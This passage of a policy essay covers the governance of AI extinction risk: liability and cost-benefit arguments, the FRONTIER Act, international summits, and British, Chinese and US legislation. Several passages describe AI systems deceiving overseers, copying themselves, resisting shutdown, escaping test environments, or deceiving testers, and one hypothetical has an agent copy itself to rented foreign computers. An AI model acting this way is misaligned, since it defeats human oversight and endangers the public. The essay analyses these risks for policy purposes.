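American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In 2003 the Supreme Court also indicated that the Constitution would rarely permit punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more, and in this example the average is 810 times. Weil doesn't expect judges to change these rules for AI. He thinks a state legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that a statute giving companies clear notice might satisfy the Constitution.

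The company also has to be able to pay. An award of $81 billion is eight times the insurance limit Weil mentions, though in his original paper he assumed insurers could be pushed to cover up to $1 trillion. Once an award is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one adds no deterrence. If the system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the company would owe $80 trillion, but its owners would lose no more than if it owed $81 billion.

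Making AI companies share liability would help a little. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make AI firms partly responsible for one another's catastrophic failures, giving each a reason to share safety technology with its rivals. In Lawfare, the same scholar presents this as a way to work around regulators' inability to keep pace with AI. But when a reader suggested dividing liability among programmers, operators and companies, Weil replied that this would raise the most that could be paid less than tenfold.

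A deeper problem is that liability can reduce this risk only if companies expect dangerous systems to fail in small ways first. A system capable of taking control might behave well until it could succeed. Companies might also train away the small failures, which cost them money, without removing the underlying danger. Weil accepts both points. He tries to address the second with the EP term, and says that if near misses are unlikely, governments will need other tools. He would also require developers to buy liability insurance that scales with a system's dangerous capabilities. An executive who thinks extinction is a fantasy would then have to persuade a cautious insurer before training or releasing the system. However, the insurer would consider only losses it might survive to pay, which exclude extinction.

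Finally, a jury would have to estimate N. Weil expects each side's experts to testify, as they do about pain and suffering, and thinks errors will matter little if juries are not biased in one direction. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula that raises damages for each warning sign present from a list. Weil finds that formula arbitrary but would welcome one simpler than his own.

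In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with critics who have suggested that tort law should only fill gaps until regulators act. He argues elsewhere that regulators have the harder task, because they must know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. That is true of a regulator who has to show that a rule is worth its cost. But a legislature can order companies to keep a working shutdown procedure without calculating the chance of extinction, while a jury using Weil's formula can't award any damages without an estimate of that chance.

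### The value of a statistical life

Officials who write safety rules put a price on deaths avoided. The value of a statistical life is the amount a group of people would together pay for small reductions in risk that, on average, save one of them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the value is $14.2 million, which is the current figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department updates the figure for prices and incomes. American agencies estimate the value mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

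Valued at $14.2 million each, 50 deaths come to $710 million. That is close to $1 billion, so the casualty and dollar thresholds in the California and New York laws are roughly consistent.

Multiplying $14.2 million by the 330 million people in the United States gives about $4.7 quadrillion. Nobody could pay that sum, which is well over a hundred times what the country produces in a year. The figure becomes usable only when multiplied by a small probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies has an expected cost of about $470 billion, or $1,420 per person. The table shows the expected cost at different probabilities. Its top two rows use the median forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

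| Chance of extinction | Expected loss, counting only Americans alive now |
|---|---|
| 3 percent (AI experts, by 2100) | $141 trillion |
| 0.38 percent (superforecasters, by 2100) | $17.8 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $469 billion |
| 1 in a million | $4.7 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | $47 million |

A rule that cost $100 billion and removed the entire risk of extinction would be well worth the money if that risk were 1 in 10,000, but not if it were 1 in a million. Officials cannot use experiments or accident records to determine which figure is closer. If the risk were 3 percent, cost-benefit analysis would stop working, because the benefit of removing it would come to $426,000 per person, more than most people could pay to remove any risk.

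In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the judge Richard Posner suggested a way to use such figures without claiming to know the probability of a disaster. Officials would start with the cost of a precaution and calculate how likely the disaster must be to justify it. They can then ask whether the disaster is plausibly that likely, which is easier than estimating its probability. However, people whose estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of a thousand may still give opposite answers.

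### How much to spend

Two more recent calculations start from assumed probabilities. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume the programme would cost $400 billion and reduce the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

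They reason as follows:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion, so the programme cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
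4. Officials count future benefits for less than present ones. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The programme passes the cost-benefit test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley want to show that the case for it doesn't depend on the welfare of people not yet born. They say an argument that did depend on it would commit governments to imposing extreme costs on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it.

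Most inputs are deliberately cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. They argue that, across a thousand worlds like ours, the programme would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The programme would fail their test if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest goes on biological threats. By Posner's method, and on their cautious inputs, the AI portion is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, which is a low bar for research funding.

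In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks the same question about AI alone. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national output in the face of a death rate of about 0.3 percent. His baseline assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent, ten years away. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million and does not count the value of future generations.

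On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 percent of its output on the problem every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If Jones includes one future generation as large as the present one, the best amount rises to 29.5 percent. He then ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent and similarly wide ranges for the other main inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of output. In almost two-thirds of the runs it was at least 1 percent, but in a third it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending achieved too little. If the baseline risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the best amount is also zero.

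The average of 8.1 percent depends on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured how much each dollar spent reduces the risk. His results support the claim that spending almost nothing needs a justification more strongly than they support any particular share. They also concern only spending, so a government could accept all of his reasoning and pay for more research without placing any new restrictions on AI companies.

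### The FRONTIER Act's test

A bill in Congress would make this kind of weighing a legal standard. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, who would report at least every six months on whether the developers' safeguards were adequate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

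The bill largely borrows California's definition of catastrophic risk, which has no upper limit, so the test covers extinction. A verifier applying it literally would need to estimate:

- the value of the model's benefits, including discoveries nobody has made yet;
- the probability of each kind of catastrophe, from an accident that kills 60 people to one that kills everybody;
- the number of deaths in each case, and whether foreigners and future generations count;
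- how much the developer's safeguards reduce those probabilities.

Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring Americans $50 billion in benefits. If the verifier counts only American deaths and values each at $14.2 million, the model fails when its chance of causing extinction exceeds about 1 in 94,000. Counting the deaths of all 8 billion people lowers the limit to about 1 in 2.3 million. The definition doesn't specify which deaths to count, or whether to subtract benefits that a rival's model would have brought anyway.

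Testing can't establish probabilities that small. If a model never tries to escape in 10,000 independent trials, the verifier can be 95 percent confident only that it tries less than about once in 3,300 trials under the same conditions. The verifier would still have to guess how often an escape would lead to extinction and whether the model had recognised the trials as tests.

The test also sets no maximum risk. In an earlier paper, Jones asked what one-time chance of killing everyone would be worth accepting if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. He found that if AI also made people live longer, relatively large risks could be worth taking. A verifier who expected cures for cancer and heart disease could therefore apply the test correctly and still approve a model with a substantial chance of causing extinction.

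In practice, verifiers would probably do something more modest. The Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for assessments and approve each verifier's methods. It could tell verifiers to check for particular controls, such as a monitoring system that the model can't switch off. Auditors could do this competently and it would be useful, but it would not establish that benefits outweigh risks.

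Liability would do little to keep verifiers careful. The bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, except where wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. Without that protection, few firms would take the job because they couldn't insure against the loss. A verifier could still lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to fail the test.

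### Precaution without a probability

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a different approach for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that regulators may reasonably try to avoid the worst outcome in these cases, as long as they consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. This was an exception to his criticism of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible harm before anyone proves it. He objected to the principle because action and inaction both carry risks.

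Sunstein's exception suits loss of control better than the FRONTIER Act's test because it doesn't require a number nobody has, but it still requires weighing extinction against the losses that restrictions would cause. Opponents can say that slowing AI down would delay cures that save millions of lives, or let a less careful country take the lead. Those losses would be smaller than extinction, but many people think they are much more likely.

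### One country and a worldwide risk

Other countries also affect the cost-benefit calculation. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimate, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country should not pay for it alone, but a coalition that shared the cost should. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, and a government that counts only its own citizens' lives will do less than the danger warrants and hope that others pay.

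A country that restricts its own AI companies also remains exposed to the risk from foreign ones, a difficulty that doesn't arise when it buys a vaccine. If American developers created 60 percent of the risk and a law halved that amount, 70 percent of the original total would remain, and more if some developers moved abroad. Shulman and Thornley add that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead, so strict rules for careful companies may not affect the most dangerous projects.

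Weil told AXRP that enforcing a ban on advanced systems worldwide would be "extraordinarily difficult". He thinks liability would be easier to enforce, though he admits it faces some of the same difficulty. An American court can order damages from a foreign company that has customers or property in the United States, but a foreign military laboratory would have little to fear from such an order.

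## 2023–2026: summits, Britain, China and the United Nations

The risk from foreign developers gives governments a reason to act together. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to keep meeting. Their later statements about extreme risk became more specific at first, then much vaguer.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

| Summit | Key words of the final text | Who did not sign |
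|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | "severe risks", including from models able to "evade human oversight" | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | The United States, Britain and China all signed |

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union described the two usual routes to extinction in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration had. They were worried about models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves without permission. They also planned to work out, before the next summit, the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced.

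At the same summit, companies went further than governments. Twenty of them promised to publish frameworks with their own risk thresholds, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, failed to publish a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited the collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals.

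The Paris meeting produced no thresholds. In the safety passage of the final statement, the signatories promised to keep addressing only one danger, the threat to the reliability of information. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because the rules may benefit the company more than the public. Britain refused to sign for a different reason, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

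Both countries then removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had announced in 2023. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change moved the institute away from some present harms, but it continued to study loss of control. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with instructions to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because nobody can demonstrate an extinction in advance, that wording fits misuse much better than loss of control.

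At New Delhi, the governments endorsed voluntary measures by industry. The United States could sign this text without changing its position, which the White House adviser Michael Kratsios summed up there: "We totally reject global governance of AI." Changes of government and the hosts' wish to include more countries and subjects explain the milder wording better than the evidence does, since the evidence did not become more reassuring in these years.

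### Britain's missing bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. After winning, it announced in the King's Speech, the government's programme for Parliament, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but listed no bill. Ministers then postponed a short bill on the most powerful models. By June 2025 they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, for 2026 at the earliest.

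By December 2025, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, had enlisted more than 100 MPs and peers to back its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

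In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for something less drastic. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. It finds, for example, that Britain has no legal power to get access to a model, no controls on how companies train and use models internally, no compulsory incident reports, and no "power to stop". The MPs had in mind incidents that year in which AI agents broke out of test environments and reached government systems. Filling these gaps would give Britain powers to act before a model is released, which the EU may lack and which California and New York chose not to take.

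Burnham's own language was by then nearly as strong as the campaigners'. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always retain control over AI. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" if AI systems begin to improve themselves without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wanted other countries to agree on four guardrails:

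- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. At home he offered a cabinet committee, £500 million for AI testing and cyber defences, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns attacks on essential services.

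A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why the government would not legislate on the most advanced models. He thought compulsory testing before release would be counter-productive and that no single country could pass such a law. His main worry, he told the BBC, was that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

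The fear of losing access has some basis. In 2024 Meta withheld new models from the European Union because of uncertainty about EU rules, and Britain is a much smaller market. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed in the EU market and signed the EU's Code of Practice. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee that listed the gaps, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds also argued that rules are no use if there is nobody to regulate, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

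His argument about the institute is harder to answer. Its testers see new models early because the companies let them, and a hostile regulator might lose that goodwill. But relying on goodwill is also a risk, since a company could withdraw its cooperation over an unwelcome test result. The government seems to have noticed this. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The proposal suggests that the government thinks a single country can regulate these companies.

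### What China has written down, and what binds

The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with extinction more directly than any other Chinese text. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and updated it a year later. The first version warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The update added preventing loss of control as a principle and described the danger as a threat to the survival and development of humanity. No binding rule in the EU, California or New York is as explicit, but the framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

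China's leaders have also begun to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. In February 2025 the government listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan. That April, President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". The same standards committee then issued guidelines, also non-binding, on how companies that offer generative AI should prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from incidents.

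China's binding rules mostly address matters other than extinction. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to register it and pass a security assessment. To pass, the company must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate and respects individual rights. China therefore already requires an official check before release, which Reynolds rejected, but officials use it chiefly to control content. The rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public so, as in the EU, they might not cover a model that escaped from a laboratory before release. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 added general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

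Chinese and American thresholds are difficult to compare in scale. The emergency guidelines sort AI incidents into four levels of severity, but Zhang and colleagues don't use those levels when they compare China with California. Their own test for an AI catastrophe is at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They call this consistent with California's SB 53 and with the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan, so they are comparing an AI law with a plan for events such as floods and earthquakes. Another Chinese scale, for industrial accidents, puts an accident in its worst class at 30 deaths or 100 million yuan of direct losses (about $14 million, far below California's $1 billion). All these thresholds are many orders of magnitude below extinction, and none of the documents has a higher tier for it.

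Chinese officials can act quickly without a law on extreme risk. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone could download, spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. A state cybersecurity centre warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data. Regulators, worried mainly about data security, soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The same power would be useful against a more dangerous system, if officials recognised the danger and wanted to stop it.

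### The United Nations and the week of 21 September 2026

At the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for international "red lines" that no AI system or user may cross. Their examples included AI that copies itself without permission and AI with control over nuclear weapons. They wanted governments to reach an agreement, with means of enforcing it, by the end of 2026, but as of early December they had not done so.

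In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, much like the one Ursula von der Leyen had proposed two years earlier. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the panel can warn governments, as it did in July 2026, but can't recommend or write a treaty. Even with that limit, the United States voted against the list of members in February 2026, joined only by Paraguay.

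The subject returned to the UN in September 2026. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the heads of technology companies urged the UN to act. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He described AI as a race that the United States was winning, and said he would call it "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

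President Xi arrived in Washington the next day for a state visit. When it ended, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about "SI incidents". The Chinese government announced the same two things but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The American title uses Trump's new name for all AI, although it sounds like a response to the extinction statement. Neither announcement limits the talks to systems that surpass humans.

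*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi did not reach a binding agreement on AI. Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, had asked for "basic inspections and safety standards", but the summit produced neither. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump again opposed global rules. But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,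 Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more decisions but is weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the trip Bessent also said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful even without a treaty, because neither side could trust the other's results if their tests measured different things.

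The alert channel could matter in a loss of control. Suppose an American company's agent copies itself to rented computers in China. The company knows what to look for, but only Chinese officials can order the computers switched off, so reaching them an hour sooner might stop the agent from spreading further. This would work only if someone answered the alert and had the authority to act on it. Public statements before the Shenzhen meeting did not settle who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

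### Whether extinction is a matter for treaties

Reynolds's remark that no one country could pass such a law is a short version of a common argument. The danger is worldwide, but a national law binds only the developers it can reach, and they may fall behind the others or move abroad. On this view, the rule should be a treaty, at least between the United States and China, and until one exists, a national law imposes costs without reducing the danger much. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who introduced the House version of the superintelligence ban, told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a domestic pause on these grounds.

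The argument is stronger for some countries than for others. If Britain banned dangerous training runs, most of the world's would continue. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, so an American law would directly cover a large part of the risk. It would not cover Chinese developers and might encourage them to catch up. These are drawbacks to weigh against the law's benefits, but people who make the argument treat them as decisive.

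Supporters of national laws reply that treaties usually follow domestic rules. Their best example is the protection of the ozone layer. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons, which destroy ozone. Nine years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which restricted those chemicals worldwide. The American ban had shown that substitutes worked, and companies that faced limits at home had a reason to want the same limits on their foreign rivals. The first binding treaty on AI also fits this pattern. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened it for signature in September 2024, a month after the EU's AI Act entered into force. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national security.

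Biological weapons are a more awkward case. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and governments signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but Congress did not make possessing them a crime until 1990. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. So a country may lead through policy and legislate later, but a treaty without verification may restrain only the countries that intend to comply.

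A few examples can't establish what treaties usually do. A stronger reply is that a treaty binds governments, and AI developers are mostly companies. The 1972 treaty left it to each country to stop people on its territory from making the weapons. In Britain, a treaty doesn't change domestic law until Parliament legislates. If Burnham secured a binding version of his Manchester Compact, with independent checks on developers and prompt incident reports, his government would need to pass much the same kind of law that Reynolds ruled out.

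Supporters of a treaty are right that national laws are not enough to prevent extinction, but that is a poor reason to postpone those laws. Treaty negotiators would have to define a dangerous model, decide who tests it and agree on what inspectors may see. Countries that already have rules can bring tested answers to those questions, and the EU has started to find out which of its answers work. A government with no rules can promise that humans will stay in control of AI, but it has no legal means of making companies comply.

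## 2025 to August 2026: federal policy in the United States

### A Senate bill about weapons

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so Congress could bind more of them than any other legislature. On 19 December 2024, five senators proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which would have created an office in the Commerce Department with the power to block the release of a dangerous model. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican who was about to retire, led the group, which included another Republican, two Democrats and an independent.

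The office would have written a test for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have run the test themselves and submitted the results. Officials would have had up to 90 days to judge whether the model made an attack easier than it would be without a model, and could have forbidden the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce that danger. Romney's bill was stronger in this respect than SB 1047, under which California's attorney general would have had to ask a court to block a release. But the sponsors promised developers a "presumption of approval" in their summary of the bill, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan).

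The bill covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and barred the office from requiring tests for anything else. Developers would have had no duty to check whether their models could copy themselves to outside computers and resist shutdown. The nearest provision was a study every two years of "unforeseen challenges and new risks". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, announced the bill under the title *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The title was only partly accurate, because the bill covered engineered pandemics, which could cause extinction, but left out loss of control. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

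### The attempt to stop state laws

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, and three days later he told officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In May, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who leads the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Lawmakers later revised the proposal so that states that kept regulating AI would lose federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. According to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the measure, and it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

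Republicans put a ban on state AI regulation in Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that most Republican governors opposed the ban, as did parents whose children had died after online harms. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, pointed out that states had protected children and musicians while Congress had failed to act. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years collapsed when she withdrew her support. Senator Ted Cruz, who had backed the ban, also voted to remove it.

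Brown and O'Brien do not mention extinction in their account of the debate, but the vote affected the laws that bear on it. The ban Cruz first proposed would have covered SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the vote.

Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and made states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. The draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and government purchasing, but the order did not list laws on catastrophic risk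 among the exemptions.

The order criticises a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination and does not name California's SB 53. But the Commerce Department's list must include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's free speech protections. SB 53 is an obvious candidate for the list because it relies mostly on disclosure.

### The race with China

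Trump justified the December order by saying that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, and that its companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. Supporters of the ban on state laws had made the same argument and named China. The argument assumes that American rules slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever harm the rules prevent.

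The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Sam Altman told Cruz that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", but a single federal law would address that complaint. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued after the July vote that keeping state protections was compatible with a national framework that speeds up American leadership (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Publishing a safety framework, as California requires, takes a large company little time, but a review before release could take much more. If the best models are only a few months ahead of what is publicly available, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate, a 90-day review would use up much of the lead in products. It would affect research less, because Romney's bill would have let a company keep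 training its next model during the review.

The second claim is weakest when the danger is loss of control, because a nation gains no advantage from being the first to build a system nobody can control. MIRI, which favours regulation, writes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) that superintelligence developed "anywhere on Earth threatens everyone". American rules alone therefore can't remove the danger, but MIRI argues that they would make the United States more credible in negotiations with other countries.

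Whether a law that slows American companies would increase the risk of extinction depends on how much it raises China's chance of building superintelligence first, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose China's chance is 20 percent, and an unregulated American project would carry a 2 percent risk of extinction and a Chinese one 3 percent. The overall risk is then 2.2 percent. Now suppose a law halves the American risk to 1 percent but raises China's chance to 30 percent. The overall risk falls to 1.6 percent. On these figures, the law would increase the overall risk only if it raised China's chance above 60 percent.

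The calculation leaves out Chinese dominance, which many supporters of the argument fear most. Philosophers count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so someone who expects a Chinese lead to produce it could oppose the law and still take existential risk seriously. The law would also have to make American companies' models safer. If it only slowed the companies down, it would raise the overall risk, assuming the Chinese project is the more dangerous one.

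In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also strongly supported an attempt to slow down on similar terms. Both treated the race to develop AI as a reason to seek an agreement, and neither supported stopping alone.

### Testing at the Energy Department

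On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill that deals with extinction much more directly than SB 53 does. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. In 2023, when he and Blumenthal questioned Altman together, Hawley had preferred lawsuits to a new regulator.

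Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data, weights and details of how it was trained. No one could release such a system without complying, and violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests, with testers as skilled as real attackers, to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term includes loss of control, "scheming behavior" (a system deceiving its designers or operators), threats to infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties or of healthy labour markets.

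The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very broad. A system meets it by doing any one of the following:

- acting against its instructions or programming;
- deviating from rules its designers or operators set;
- changing its operating rules or safety limits without permission;
- operating beyond its intended scope;
- pursuing goals its designers or operators did not intend;
- undermining oversight or shutdown;
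- otherwise behaving unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

A chatbot that writes 600 words when its user asked for 500 may meet the first test. Such breadth matters less here than it would in a ban, because the definition only sets what officials study. But Congress would learn little about extinction from a count of "loss-of-control scenarios" that included such trivial failures.

The definition of "artificial superintelligence" is narrower. The system must be able to work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, and to match or exceed human performance across most domains. It must also have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". An AI that could easily acquire all of these characteristics also counts. Because danger is part of the definition, a company could argue that its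 system is not a superintelligence because the company has made it safe.

The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would have to cover standards, licensing and the monitoring of computing hardware. It would also have to include an evaluation of whether the tested systems might approach superintelligence and "pose existential risks to humanity", a phrase the bill does not define. The department would prepare options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

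The 2022 Act also ordered a study of existential risk, but gave officials no right to information from companies. Here officials could examine the systems directly, but could respond to the results only by writing to Congress. A developer has to take part in the tests but does not have to pass them, so a company could still release a model that had deceived the testers.

MIRI supports the bill but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The bill partly addresses this, because a company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run, and the department may then request information from it. But the company does not have to announce the run, so officials might not know when to ask.

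### A call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published another open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The institute's introduction lists "potential human extinction" among the concerns, after lost jobs and freedoms and threats to national security.

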